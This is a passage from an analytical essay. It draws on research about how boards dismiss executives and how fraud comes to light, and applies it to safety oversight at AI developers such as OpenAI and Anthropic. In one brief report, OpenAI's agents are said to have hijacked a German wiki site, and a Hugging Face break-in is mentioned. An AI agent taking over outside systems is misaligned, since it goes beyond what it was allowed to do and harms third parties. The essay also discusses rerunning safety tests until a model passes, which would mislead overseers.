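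A resignation is more useful to the remaining overseers if the director explains it. In *Boardroom brawls*, Agrawal and Chen (2017) studied major disputes between directors. According to the University of Alabama's summary of the research, also titled *Boardroom Brawls*, directors left over how the board worked, managers who put their own interests before shareholders', and finance or strategy. Such disputes can usefully draw attention to serious problems, but many directors leave quietly. In *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, Dewally and Peck found that those who left quietly were mostly in their mid-sixties and retiring altogether, while those who announced their resignations were about ten years younger and still had careers.

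A public resignation can get investors' attention. In April 2025 Jared Dourdeville, a director of the motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson, resigned with a five-page letter about the company's culture, transparency and accountability. Woodruff Sawyer, an insurance broker, reports that the share price fell about 11%. Investors in a listed AI developer might react the same way, but they would be reacting to what the letter meant for profits.

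Formal protection does not always keep dissenting directors in place. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". Fried and Reiter describe what followed. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Unilever objected, and in 2022 it gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. In 2025 Ben & Jerry's passed to a new owner, which imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified the chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the new owner's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board. The former directors are challenging the changes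 in court.

### The case for reversing the board

Fried and Reiter draw a different lesson from Ben & Jerry's and apply it to OpenAI. They think overseers with a social mission may resist investors too much, because they are "agents without principals" whom nobody can replace. Most scholars worry that such overseers will resist too little. Fried and Reiter argue that the directors at both companies harmed or endangered investors and also set back their own mission. Ben & Jerry's ice cream stayed on sale in Israel, and Altman remained at OpenAI. Murati and Sutskever, whom Fried and Reiter count among OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers, later left and founded companies that could compete with it. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to people with money at risk would have caused either crisis.

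The employees also had a good case. Many of them knew far more than the part-time directors did about working under Altman, and the directors had not shown them the evidence. Under the law that applied to OpenAI's nonprofit, generally only a director or a state attorney general could have sued over the board's conduct, and neither was likely to act within days. If the dismissal had been a false alarm, little except a staff revolt could have corrected it before the company fell apart. Directors who know they will have to convince their staff also have a strong reason to check their facts first.

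But employees' power to reverse dismissals is a useful check only if they reverse unjustified dismissals more often than justified ones. Suppose that half of all dismissals are justified, and that employees reverse 90% of the unjustified ones and 20% of the justified ones. Eight out of nine of the dismissals that stand will then be justified. If employees reverse 90% of both kinds, only half of those that stand will be justified, the same share as with no check, and the board will have lost most of its power to dismiss executives.

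OpenAI's revolt looks closer to the second case. Most of the employees had not seen the memo, so they couldn't judge whether it was right. Even if every line of it had been true, their shares would still have been at risk and Microsoft's offer would have been just as attractive. The revolt is therefore good evidence that the board had failed to persuade people, but it does little to show that Altman had done nothing wrong.

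Fried and Reiter claim that the directors defeated their own purpose. This also assumes that the purpose was safety, which WilmerHale denied in its review. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have had other motives. Their evidence covers only two companies, so it can show that overseers sometimes make things worse, but not how often.

### A board without power or a board without a case

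OpenAI's directors may have lost because nobody could have won against that much money, or because they had prepared badly. The first explanation calls for contracts and pay arrangements that make a revolt less attractive, and the second calls for better evidence and a better way of presenting it. Three kinds of preparation would help to tell the explanations apart, and OpenAI's board did none of them properly.

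A named successor would have given employees someone to stay for. OpenAI's directors had no succession plan and had not secured Murati's support in advance. Most American public companies also lacked a formal succession plan, according to a 2014 survey cited in *CEO succession roulette* (2022). *Changing of the Guards* found that public companies with such a plan had less uncertainty around a change of chief executive and relied less on interim leaders. That may be because stable companies are more likely to plan, but agreeing on a successor beforehand could plausibly help too.

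The directors could also have disclosed a record of what they had found without releasing Sutskever's 52 pages. A short list of Altman's disputed statements, with dates and the documents that contradicted them, might have been enough for senior staff and the main investors, if somebody had first checked each item with the people involved. The list could have left out informants' names, although colleagues might have guessed some of them.

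Contacting investors and staff before the vote is the riskiest preparation, because any of them might warn the chief executive. But a board can do some of this work before it has a particular dismissal in mind. It could require that contracts for computing power continue no matter who runs the company, and that employees' share sales not depend on one person staying. It could also meet senior researchers regularly, so that they already know the board's members if the board later needs them to believe its account.

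If a board did all this and employees and investors still forced it to retreat, lack of power would be the natural explanation. At OpenAI, both explanations are probably partly true. A better case might have kept Murati on the board's side, which would have made it easier for others to stay. It seems less likely that any document would have persuaded hundreds of people to risk a fortune over how Altman had described a safety review.

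### What carries over to founder-led AI companies

The finding that dismissals usually do no lasting harm comes mainly from companies unlike OpenAI. In the sample of Huson and colleagues, the median departing chief executive was 63, had been in the job for seven and a half years and owned 0.2% of the shares. The median company had about 16,000 employees, far too many for a rival to hire within days. A founder who recruited the staff and attracted the investors is much harder to replace, and some founders also have voting power. Anthropic's founders hold a majority on general shareholder matters, though its trust elects most of the directors. The finding should therefore apply only weakly to AI companies, and least of all to a young one whose value lies in a few hundred people.

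Denis and Denis's finding about outside pressure is more relevant, but it suggests that dismissals would be harder at AI developers. Large shareholders often help to remove a chief executive whose company is losing money, but they have less reason to help when profits are growing and the complaint is that he concealed a safety problem. A safety board may have to act without the shareholder support that made many ordinary dismissals possible, and sometimes despite shareholder opposition.

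Directors' reluctance to dissent alone does not depend on the kind of company, so it should apply to AI companies too. Altman had no formal power to remove OpenAI's directors, because they chose their own successors. Even so, three of the four who voted against him lost their seats in the settlement.

The warning about regression to the mean also applies here. Serious accidents are rare, so a developer that dismissed its chief executive after one would probably go a few years without another under almost any chief executive. The board could easily mistake that for proof that the dismissal was right, and there would be too few similar developers for a comparison to show whether it was.

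## When boards dismiss chief executives and what information they act on

OpenAI's directors dismissed a co-founder when the company was growing fast and had no bad financial results. Ordinary company boards seldom dismiss chief executives, and when they do, it is usually after a poor year or two. It is harder to establish what those boards knew when they decided, because they meet in private and companies say little about their reasons.

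### How often boards dismiss, and how researchers can tell

In *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover*, Flepp studied the American companies in the S&P 1500 index between 1993 and 2018. Their boards dismissed chief executives over job performance in 2.9% of about 28,000 company-years, or about once every 34 years for an average company.

Such counts depend on guesswork. Companies don't have to say why a chief executive left, and both sides usually want the departure to look voluntary. Researchers call a departure "forced turnover" if they classify it as a dismissal. Many use a procedure that Parrino published in 1997, which Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, describe as follows:

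1. A departure is forced if the press reports that the board fired the chief executive or pushed him out, or that he left under pressure or over policy differences.
2. Any other departure of a chief executive under 60 is also forced if the stated reason is not death, poor health or a new job, or if he retires with less than six months' notice.
3. A departure that only step 2 identified becomes voluntary again if the press convincingly explains it by reasons unrelated to the company, or if he stays on as chairman.

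Studies using this or similar procedures typically classify 13% to 21% of departures as forced. They miss many polite dismissals, especially of people over 60. The departure of the Israeli chief executive whose directors told him he was wrong for the job would probably count as voluntary, because he left for another company. Researchers usually start from a yearly list of chief executives, so the data can also omit a dismissal that is quickly reversed, such as that of Altman, who was back within a week.

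Jenter and Lewellen ignored the stated reasons and looked at how much more often chief executives leave when results are bad. They ranked companies by share returns relative to their industry over about three years. In the best-performing tenth, about 7.7% of chief executives left each year, presumably for reasons unrelated to performance. In the worst tenth, about 18.7% left. Since 7.7% would have left anyway, poor performance can only have driven out some of the remaining 92.3%, and the share of those who left because of it is

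(0.187 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077) ≈ 12%.

Jenter and Lewellen define "performance-induced turnover" as departures that would not have happened had performance been good, whatever the company called them. Across 23,399 years of tenure between 1993 and 2011, it averaged 4.4% a year, or 38% of all departures. This estimate is cautious because it assumes that no chief executive in the best-performing tenth left over performance. Their other method assumes that such departures gradually fall towards zero as performance improves, and gives 6.4% a year, or 55% of departures.

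Bad results therefore end about twice as many chief executives' tenures as the usual counts of dismissals suggest. But some of these executives may have quit without pressure from the board. This estimate also leaves out executives whom boards dismissed for misconduct while the company was doing well, the cases that matter most for concealment.

### Why boards rarely dismiss and learn slowly

Economists often model a board as estimating its chief executive's ability from the company's results and dismissing him once the estimate falls below some threshold. In these models, such as Taylor's from 2010, the threshold depends on what a dismissal costs. If directors think a successor would be worth $30 million more to the company but the change would cost $50 million, they keep the current chief executive. Taylor and several other economists attribute the rarity of dismissals to weak governance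 and entrenchment, meaning that chief executives have made themselves hard to remove.

Jenter and Lewellen think entrenchment, a chief executive's growing power over the board, explains less of the fall in forced turnover over a chief executive's tenure than it seems to. Forced turnover falls from 4.6% in the second year to 1.0% from the seventeenth year on, but chief executives who have served that long are mostly near retirement age, when the standard procedure rarely counts a departure as forced. Performance-induced turnover falls much less, from 7.0% to 5.3%.

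They also tested how boards learn. If a chief executive's ability never changed, every year's results would be equally informative, and each new year's would change the board's estimate of him less than the last. For example, if the board's first impression counted as much as one year of results, the latest year's results would make up half of its estimate after one year and a tenth after nine years.

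In practice, boards deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive give results from three years ago about a third of the weight of last year's, and mostly ignore anything older. They react about equally strongly to a bad year throughout at least the first ten years of a chief executive's tenure. Either boards are still unsure of the executive's ability after a decade, or they act as though it often changes, perhaps because the company or its market changes.

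Ignoring a chief executive's old results makes sense if the job has changed. It makes less sense when judging candour, because a false statement from four years ago is still good evidence about whether to believe the executive's next statement.

### Industry slumps, lucky returns and forced share sales

Boards also dismiss chief executives for events the executives did not cause. In *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan (2015) collected 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009, of which 875 were forced. A board judging a chief executive fairly should subtract whatever happened to the whole industry, but boards did this only in part. When an industry's performance fell from the top tenth of its range to the bottom tenth, the probability of a dismissal doubled.

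Boards may have good reasons to dismiss more chief executives in a slump, which can test skills that did not matter before or call for a different kind of leader. But Jenter and Kanaan found that industry performance had little effect on whether boards dismissed chief executives who were beating their competitors, and a large effect for those who were lagging. In good times, boards kept many underperformers whom they would have dismissed in bad times. AI developers have been in a boom for years, so a weak chief executive at one of them is probably less likely to be dismissed than the same person would be in a declining industry.

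An industry slump might still give a board some useful information, so Flepp looked for a signal that gives it none. A company whose shares returned 0.2% last year did not do meaningfully better than one whose shares returned −0.2%. Nobody can control a share price that precisely, so it is a matter of luck which side of zero a company lands on. If boards treat the two companies differently, they must be reacting to the sign of the return. This method is called a regression discontinuity design, and it compares cases just above and just below a cut-off.

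Flepp found that a barely positive return made a chief executive's dismissal about 1.9 percentage points less likely than a barely negative one, roughly halving the risk. Companies that narrowly beat the S&P 500 were also less likely to dismiss their chief executives than those that narrowly missed it. Over the years, boards paid less attention to whether the return was positive and more to whether it beat the index, though both thresholds are arbitrary. These findings apply only to companies close to the thresholds.

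*Do Directors Respond to Stock Mispricing?* (Goldman, 2023) examines a meaningless signal, a fall in the share price that has nothing to do with the company. When investors suddenly withdraw money from a mutual fund, the fund has to sell shares, which pushes down their prices. Goldman calculated the expected selling pressure from what each fund owned before the withdrawals, so a fund manager's private doubts about a company could not explain the result. After a severe shock, share prices fell by about 10% and recovered within about a year. Among 1,573 large American companies, a typical shock raised the chance that the chief executive would leave by about a tenth.

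Directors may have known that the fall meant nothing and acted anyway. Goldman found little sign that boards with less access to information reacted more strongly. Boards reacted more strongly when their independent directors were young, were close to re-election and had few other board seats, which suggests that these directors were thinking about their reputations. This evidence is only descriptive, but it suggests a problem that better information would not solve.

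Boards may also rely on rough comparisons with other companies. *Interlocked Benchmarking* (2026) proposes that directors judge a chief executive against the other companies whose boards they sit on. In its sample of 2,590 public companies, 58.7% of independent directors sat on several boards. *How Boards Use Competitor CEO Awards to Interpret Firm Performance* (2026) proposes that awards won by rival chief executives affect how much weight a board gives to its own company's results. A board cannot learn from either comparison whether its chief executive is honest with it.

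### What directors learn in person

Some boards use better information than such crude figures. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development invested in private equity funds that bought stakes in companies across formerly communist countries. Its staff wrote a confidential report on each company twice a year, drawing on board notes, accounts, site visits and interviews. Cornelli, Kominek and Ljungqvist (2012), in *Monitoring Managers*, used these reports to see what the directors of 473 companies knew and what they did about it. The boards dismissed 181 of the 665 chief executives these companies employed.

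The reports contained two kinds of information. "Hard information" was the company's performance against its budget, which anyone could check. "Soft information" was knowledge from conversations and observation that doesn't appear in published figures, such as a director's opinion that the chief executive lacked discipline. Cornelli and colleagues graded performance against budget on a five-point scale. A drop of one grade raised the chance of a dismissal the following year by 8.5 percentage points. The chance rose by 30.6 percentage points if directors had come to think the chief executive was incompetent or a poor match for the company.

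The directors did not judge chief executives' competence by the accounts alone. In 46% of the cases where they first called a chief executive incompetent, the company had just met or beaten its budget. In 89% of the cases where a company missed its budget, they did not go on to call its chief executive incompetent. They also did not dismiss people for honest mistakes or for accidents such as a warehouse fire. This is impressive because other boards tend to punish bad luck.

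In the same study, boards dismissed chief executives more often once the law let them act alone. At first, many of these boards needed a shareholder vote to dismiss a chief executive, but over time 13 countries removed that requirement. The dismissal rate averaged 3.2% a year in the five years before the change, rose to 13.3% in the year the new law took effect, and then settled at around 9%. Directors had complained about incompetence just as often before the change, so the new laws evidently let them act on opinions they already held.

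After the reforms, budget figures mattered no more than before, but soft information mattered over twice as much. A board's belief that the chief executive was incompetent raised the chance of a dismissal by about 22 percentage points before the reforms and by about 49 after them. Cornelli and colleagues give the plausible reason that anyone can show a missed budget to a shareholders' meeting, but incompetence is much easier to prove to fellow directors who have watched the chief executive at work. OpenAI's directors had similar difficulty convincing employees and investors in 2023.

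These boards had advantages that safety boards may lack. Their members included professional investors with money at stake, most of whom were new to the companies and had no long friendship with the chief executive to protect. The soft information mostly concerned competence, which directors can observe in meetings, whereas an executive who is concealing something will try to keep any sign of it out of those meetings.

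Other evidence also suggests that directors rely more on published figures when they know less. Companies with fewer outside directors living near headquarters tie the removal of chief executives more closely to the share price. *CEO Turnover in LBOs* studied companies that private equity investors bought and took off the stock market. After the investors replaced the outside directors, chief executives left less often and their jobs depended less on performance, yet the companies did better when the investors were more involved. Cornelli and colleagues found that turnover fell from 14.5% to 9.2%. A board that rarely dismisses chief executives may therefore be well informed rather than inattentive. Succession planning may also help, because *Changing of the Guards* found that boards with succession plans relied mainly on information specific to their own company.

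### What independence rules changed

Since 2003, America's two main stock exchanges have required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and to let only independent directors nominate new directors. Like Duchin and colleagues, Guo and Masulis compared companies that had to change with similar companies that already complied. Their study, *Board Structure and Monitoring* (2019), covered 1,231 companies between 1996 and 2009.

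Before the rules, a fall in a company's share performance from the 75th percentile to the 25th raised the chance of a dismissal by about 1.5 percentage points at companies without an independent majority on the board. After the rules, this effect grew by 2.4 points relative to companies that had already complied. Independent nominating committees had nearly as large an effect, even at companies that already had an independent board. The effect was stronger where the chief executive had previously sat on the committee. Changes to audit and pay committees made no measurable difference.

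The result for nominating committees is more useful for safety boards because it suggests that who picks the directors matters, as well as how independent they look. A director whose next term depends on the chief executive has a reason to be lenient. That pressure should be weaker at Anthropic, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the directors, than it was on OpenAI's old board, where Altman helped choose new directors.

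However, boards that react more strongly to performance do not necessarily judge it better. Goldman found that the reaction to meaningless price falls came from companies with independent boards, and that the move to independent majorities made affected companies react more. Some of the extra vigilance that Guo and Masulis measured may therefore have been a response to noise.

Their comparison group may also have changed. *How Sarbanes-Oxley Affects Board Changes and CEO Turnover* (2017) found that chief executives left less often at companies that already met the new requirements. Some of these companies removed an independent director and then became less likely to dismiss a poorly performing chief executive. If the companies that already complied became more lenient, those that had to change would look stricter by comparison. The finding may still hold, but the size of the benefit is less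 certain.

### When boards act on concealment

Most of this research concerns poor performance, but some of it looks at executives who misled people. *Internal corporate governance, CEO turnover, and earnings management* (Hazarika, Karpoff and Nahata, 2012) examines companies that used accounting judgements to make their profits look higher or lower. The more a company did this, the more likely its chief executive was to be forced out, and the sooner it happened. Voluntary departures showed no such link.

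The link held at companies that were doing well, where the headline figures gave directors no reason to look for trouble. It also held after Hazarika and colleagues allowed for corrected accounts and enforcement by regulators, so boards seem to have acted on manipulation before it had public consequences. This is the most encouraging evidence that ordinary boards can detect concealment, though directors may have dismissed some of these people for other faults that often accompany manipulation. Profits are also easier to check than safety claims, because an auditor can see when reported profits far exceed the cash coming in.

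The private equity boards were good at spotting incompetence, but complaints about a chief executive's conduct led to few extra dismissals. Directors at 27 companies complained about laziness, lax cost control, self-dealing or empire-building. Such complaints raised the probability of dismissal by only about two percentage points, which could easily be chance. Seven chief executives were suspected of self-dealing, including one case in which the management team was caught producing false invoices to inflate results. Three of the seven owned a majority of the shares, so the board could not dismiss them. A fourth later cleared his name. The boards dismissed two of the other three, and the last bankrupted his company. There are very few cases, but lack of power seems to explain at least as much of the inaction as leniency does.

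Boards are much more likely to act once misconduct is public, though they are still far from certain to do so. Jenter and Lewellen followed 412 chief executives who were in office when a period of misconduct ended. The misconduct came to light later and included misstated accounts, conduct that led shareholders to sue, and the backdating of share options to make them more valuable. Over the next five years, 21% of these chief executives left each year, compared with 12% in other years. The rate was 26% after shareholder lawsuits and 16% after backdating.

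Of the 412 chief executives, 231 left within those five years, and the standard procedure classified 49% of these departures as forced. That is about 113 visible dismissals, or 27% of the chief executives. The true share is probably higher, because some dismissals look voluntary and some chief executives may have left after the data ended. Even so, many chief executives kept their jobs for years after misconduct under their leadership.

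Managers whom the authorities personally blame are much more likely to lose their jobs. Jenter and Lewellen cite a 2008 study by Karpoff, Lee and Martin, which found that the vast majority of managers identified as culpable in American enforcement actions lost theirs. The two findings are compatible because a chief executive can be in office during misconduct without any regulator naming him. An official finding of blame also means directors do not have to prove the case themselves. But a typical enforcement case lasts almost five years.

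Jenter and Lewellen conclude that boards appear willing to forgive misconduct if the company is doing well enough. Misconduct raised the chance of a performance-induced departure from about 6% to 16% a year, but they found no significant increase at companies that performed very well. Few companies do that well, so the data could easily miss a modest effect. Similarly, departures rose after activist investors bought a large stake or big institutions sold theirs, but not detectably at the companies that performed very well.

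Founders get a different kind of protection against dismissal. Jenter and Lewellen used a rough test for founders, counting anyone who was chief executive when the company first appeared in standard financial databases. The table shows their estimates of how often founders and other chief executives leave in a given year.

| Type of departure | Founders | Other chief executives |
|---|---|---|
| Forced turnover | 2.5% | 3.1% |
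| Performance-induced turnover | 7.9% | 6.9% |
| Departures unrelated to performance | 3.4% | 6.3% |

Boards openly dismiss founders a little less often than other chief executives, but founders leave after bad results at least as often. They leave much less often for other reasons. Jenter and Lewellen offer two explanations. Founders may enjoy the job and put off retiring while things go well, or directors may find it hard to remove a founder for anything except a poor share price. The second is more worrying for safety boards, because it would make it hard to remove a founder for concealing a safety problem at a profitable company.

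### What a safety board would act on

A safety board that has no measure of safety may rely on measures of something else. Revenue, user numbers and the company's valuation (or, at Anthropic, its share price) are always available, and strong figures make a chief executive look competent and trustworthy. If the usual patterns hold, the chief executive of a fast-growing developer in a booming industry will be unusually safe from dismissal, and a founder safer still, for reasons unrelated to how candid he is.

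Suppose a board treats a model as dangerous if it scores 50 or more on a safety test. Scores of 49 and 51 may mean almost the same thing, but judging by how boards treat returns on either side of zero, directors would probably relax at the first and worry at the second. Executives also have more control over a test result than over a share price, because they can rerun the test. If a borderline model has an even chance of passing each time, three attempts give it an 87.5% chance of passing at least once. Directors would therefore need to know how many times the test was run as well as the best result.

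The private equity boards suggest that personal knowledge can fill part of the gap. The experts on OpenAI's SSC might sense from a conversation that an executive does not understand a risk or is avoiding a question. With no falling share price to support that impression, they would need the power to act on it without first convincing outsiders. They would also need to talk to people other than the chief executive, since even directors who had dealt with Altman for years learned of his alleged statement about GPT-4 Turbo only through Murati.

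## Who brings concealed conduct to light

OpenAI's directors learned most of what they knew about Altman's conduct inside the company from Sutskever and Murati. Corporate fraud cases provide the best evidence of how often other boards depend on informants like these and what happens to the people who speak up. Fraud is a kind of concealment, and it leaves a record in lawsuits and news reports when it is exposed.

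### Who uncovered large American frauds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied the frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed suits that judges had dismissed, suits settled for under $3 million, and some that did not concern deception by management, which left 216 cases. These are alleged frauds, because the companies settled before any verdict and almost never admitted wrongdoing.

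For each case, the three researchers read about 800 news articles to identify who first brought the misconduct to light, which was often not the person the press later celebrated. At Enron, for example, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the Enron whistleblower. A law student and at least one of the researchers coded every case separately, and a year later the researchers coded them all again without looking at the earlier results. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have good reason to hide their part in exposing a scandal, so the researchers credited them if bets against a company had risen unusually sharply beforehand.

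The company's own managers or directors revealed 64 of the 216 frauds, or 30% (34% before the adjustment for short sellers). The table shows who revealed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14% | 14% |
| Stock analysts | 14% | 16% |
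| Media | 13% | 24% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 11% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% | 6% |
| Customers or competitors | 5% | 2% |
| Shareholders | 3% | 4% |
| Law firms | 3% | 2% |

In a 2007 draft with the same title, Dyck, Morse and Zingales reported somewhat different figures: 19% for employees, 16% for industry regulators, 14% each for the media and auditors, and 6% for the SEC. Employees come first in both versions. Their true share may be higher, because the researchers could not tell when an employee had secretly tipped off a journalist.

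The study gives no separate figure for boards. Directors and managers together account for the 30%, so directors alone can't have revealed more than that and probably revealed much less. Dyck and colleagues note that the vast majority of these internal cases came with a change of management or a financial crisis. In many of them, a new chief executive may simply have examined his predecessor's accounts. But a board that stops a fraud early keeps it out of the newspapers and therefore out of the sample, so boards may catch much more fraud than the sample shows.

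Auditors, analysts, short sellers, shareholders, law firms and the SEC made 79 of the 152 outside discoveries. They mainly examine finances, and few of them would notice a missing safety test. That leaves mostly employees, journalists and whatever regulators exist to expose concealment at an AI developer. AI has no long-established counterpart to the agencies that inspect aircraft or drugs, although Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reported that California's attorney general had sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena and that federal regulators had opened an inquiry.

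Outside researchers can also bring incidents to light. According to Nolan, OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but disclosed this only after independent researchers revealed it. The delay in telling the public does not show what OpenAI's directors knew.

### How much fraud stays hidden, and for how long

All 216 frauds eventually came to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many frauds are never detected. It uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron and about a fifth of all large listed companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors. These auditors had strong reason to look closely for fraud, as did journalists and short sellers looking for another case like Enron. The paper counts only frauds that began before this extra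 scrutiny, so fear of it could not have deterred them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that over the same period fraud comes to light at 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of former Andersen clients. If fraud was equally common in both groups, ordinary scrutiny finds at most one fraud in three. It probably finds fewer, because even the intense scrutiny of Andersen's former clients must have missed some. If that scrutiny caught 80% of their frauds, the true rate was 3.75%, and ordinary scrutiny finds about 27% of frauds.

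Dyck and colleagues' best estimate was that 33% of frauds come to light in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The estimates ranged from 29% to 52% depending on the definition of misconduct. They concluded that about 10% of large listed American companies are committing securities fraud in an average year.

If Andersen was a bad auditor whose clients committed more fraud than other companies, more fraud came to light among them partly because there was more to find, and the usual detection rate is higher than one in three. The study cites earlier work that found no difference between Andersen's clients and other companies in how often they had to correct their accounts. I expect detection to be even lower for safety matters at AI developers, where fewer people are looking, but nobody has measured it.

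Both studies cover an economic boom and its aftermath. The later one cites research finding that companies start more frauds in booms, when monitoring is looser and there is more to gain from cheating. AI developers are in such a boom now.

How long frauds last before discovery is harder to establish. Dyck and colleagues measured duration by the period each lawsuit covered and capped it at three years, which hides how long the longest cases lasted. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, reported in 2024 that the typical case its members investigated lasted 12 months before anyone noticed. Most of those cases were thefts by employees, and any such average leaves out frauds that nobody discovers. Still, a year is a long time at an AI developer, which may release several models in that period.

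### Why insiders speak or stay silent

Employees have an advantage in exposing wrongdoing because they can come across it in their ordinary work. Dyck and colleagues estimated that access to inside information made a potential detector about 15 percentage points more likely to reveal a fraud. They found no measurable advantage when they gave larger frauds more weight, perhaps because outsiders put more effort into uncovering large frauds.

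Money also motivates people to report fraud. Under the American False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. The Act often applies to healthcare companies because they send many of their bills to the government. Employees revealed 41% of the healthcare frauds exposed by someone outside management (7 of 17), compared with 14% in other industries. The healthcare sample is small, but the difference remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and the number of management layers in each industry. The rewards did not seem to attract baseless claims either. The researchers screened out 43% of healthcare lawsuits as dismissed or too small (13 of 30), compared with 58% elsewhere (272 of 471).

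This kind of reward would be difficult to copy for AI safety, because it comes out of recovered money, and a developer that hides a bad test result has not necessarily taken money from anyone. The reward would also have to outweigh what an informant could lose on their own shares. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million of equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

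Employees who reveal fraud may gain these rewards, but they also risk retaliation. Dyck and colleagues looked closely at 27 cases in which employees had revealed the fraud. The employees stayed anonymous in ten of them. In 14 of the other 17 (82%), the named employee reported losing the job, quitting under pressure or ending up with significantly different duties. These are mostly the employees' own accounts, and some of the employees were already in disputes with their employers. But all of these employees had weighed the risks and decided to speak, and those who stayed silent may well have expected worse.

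One of the 17 was a safety case. George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, raised concerns about how it handled spent nuclear fuel. He appeared on the cover of *Time* magazine, and his co-workers shunned him. He later said that he wouldn't do it if he had the choice again.

Legal protection did not clearly make employees more likely to expose fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made it illegal for listed companies to punish employees who report fraud, and required audit committees to set up a confidential, anonymous channel for complaints about accounting. Employees' share of outside discoveries then fell from 18% to 13%, though the later figure rests on only five cases. Auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%. Among other changes, the act had given audit committees the power to hire and fire auditors. Dyck and colleagues could not separate the effect of this change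 from that of auditors' greater fear of lawsuits after Andersen's collapse, but the rise is at least consistent with the case for independent staff.

### WorldCom and Wells Fargo

At WorldCom, an American telecoms company, the board acted quickly once an informant reached it. In the spring of 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, and her team found that the company had booked billions of dollars of everyday costs as long-term investments, which inflated its profits. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the audit. She went instead to Max Bobbitt, the director who chaired the audit committee. About two weeks later, on June 25, the board dismissed Sullivan and the company announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion. Cooper stayed at the company for about two more years.

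Several things helped her. She had a recognised route to a director, although she also reported to Sullivan on administrative matters. Her evidence was in the ledgers, so WorldCom's new outside auditor could check it within days. Sullivan could not give a convincing explanation, and no group of employees threatened to leave with him. Even so, the false entries had begun more than a year earlier, and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy within a month of the announcement.

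Despite far more warning, the directors of Wells Fargo, a large American bank, understood much less. Branch employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the pressure in 2013. According to the independent directors' own April 2017 report, managers told the board's risk committee in May 2015 that the bank had dismissed 230 employees over sales practices. The directors learned that it had dismissed about 5,300 over roughly five years only when the bank settled with regulators in September 2016.

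The directors had an interest in blaming management, and their report does not excuse their failure to ask for a total. They could easily have asked, since the personnel department had the records and a board does not need an informant to obtain a number that it knows exists. But directors seldom ask for a second figure when the first is plausible, as 230 was.

The bank also had an ethics hotline. A Wells Fargo manager lost his job in 2010 after reporting suspected fraud, partly through that hotline. In 2017, seven years later, the US Department of Labor ordered the bank to rehire him and pay him about $5.4 million. The bank said it would contest the order.

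### What the law offers employees of AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets some AI employees raise concerns with directors without going through their managers. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must let employees who work on the most serious safety risks report anonymously. The employee must believe in good faith that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

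The company must update the informant every month on what it is doing about the report. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

SB 53 separately forbids developers from punishing these employees for taking such concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. An employee who sues need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a high standard, that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report.

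For a safety board, the channel has several gaps:

- **Speed.** A report filed just after a quarterly update can wait nearly three months, by which time the model in question may be on sale.
- **Readers.** Executives receive the reports along with the directors, unless a report accuses them by name. An informant who describes a missing test without knowing who suppressed it may be informing the person responsible.
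- **Eligibility.** Contractors and most staff outside safety work fall outside the channel. A company lawyer who knew that an executive had misquoted legal advice might not qualify.
- **Subject.** Misleading the board about a review of a moderately risky product might be neither a catastrophic danger nor a breach of the act.
- **Recipients.** The act refers to the developer's own directors. Kolter, the SSC's chair, has no seat on the OpenAI Group's board, and Anthropic's trustees are not directors either. They would need a separate agreement to be sure of seeing the reports.

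Other laws fill some of these gaps. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but only when they reasonably believe that something illegal has happened. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report accounting violations or fraud on investors, mainly at listed companies. The SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in larger cases, so an employee who shows that a developer misled investors about safety could in principle earn a reward. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and sometimes protects people who go to the press.

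A federal whistleblower law for AI employees was still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. They argue that ordinary whistleblower law fails AI workers because it protects people who report violations, and many of the risks these workers worry about are not yet illegal.

### OpenAI's dismissals and a resignation

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside research group that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Neither side disputes these facts, but they disagree about why the three were dismissed.

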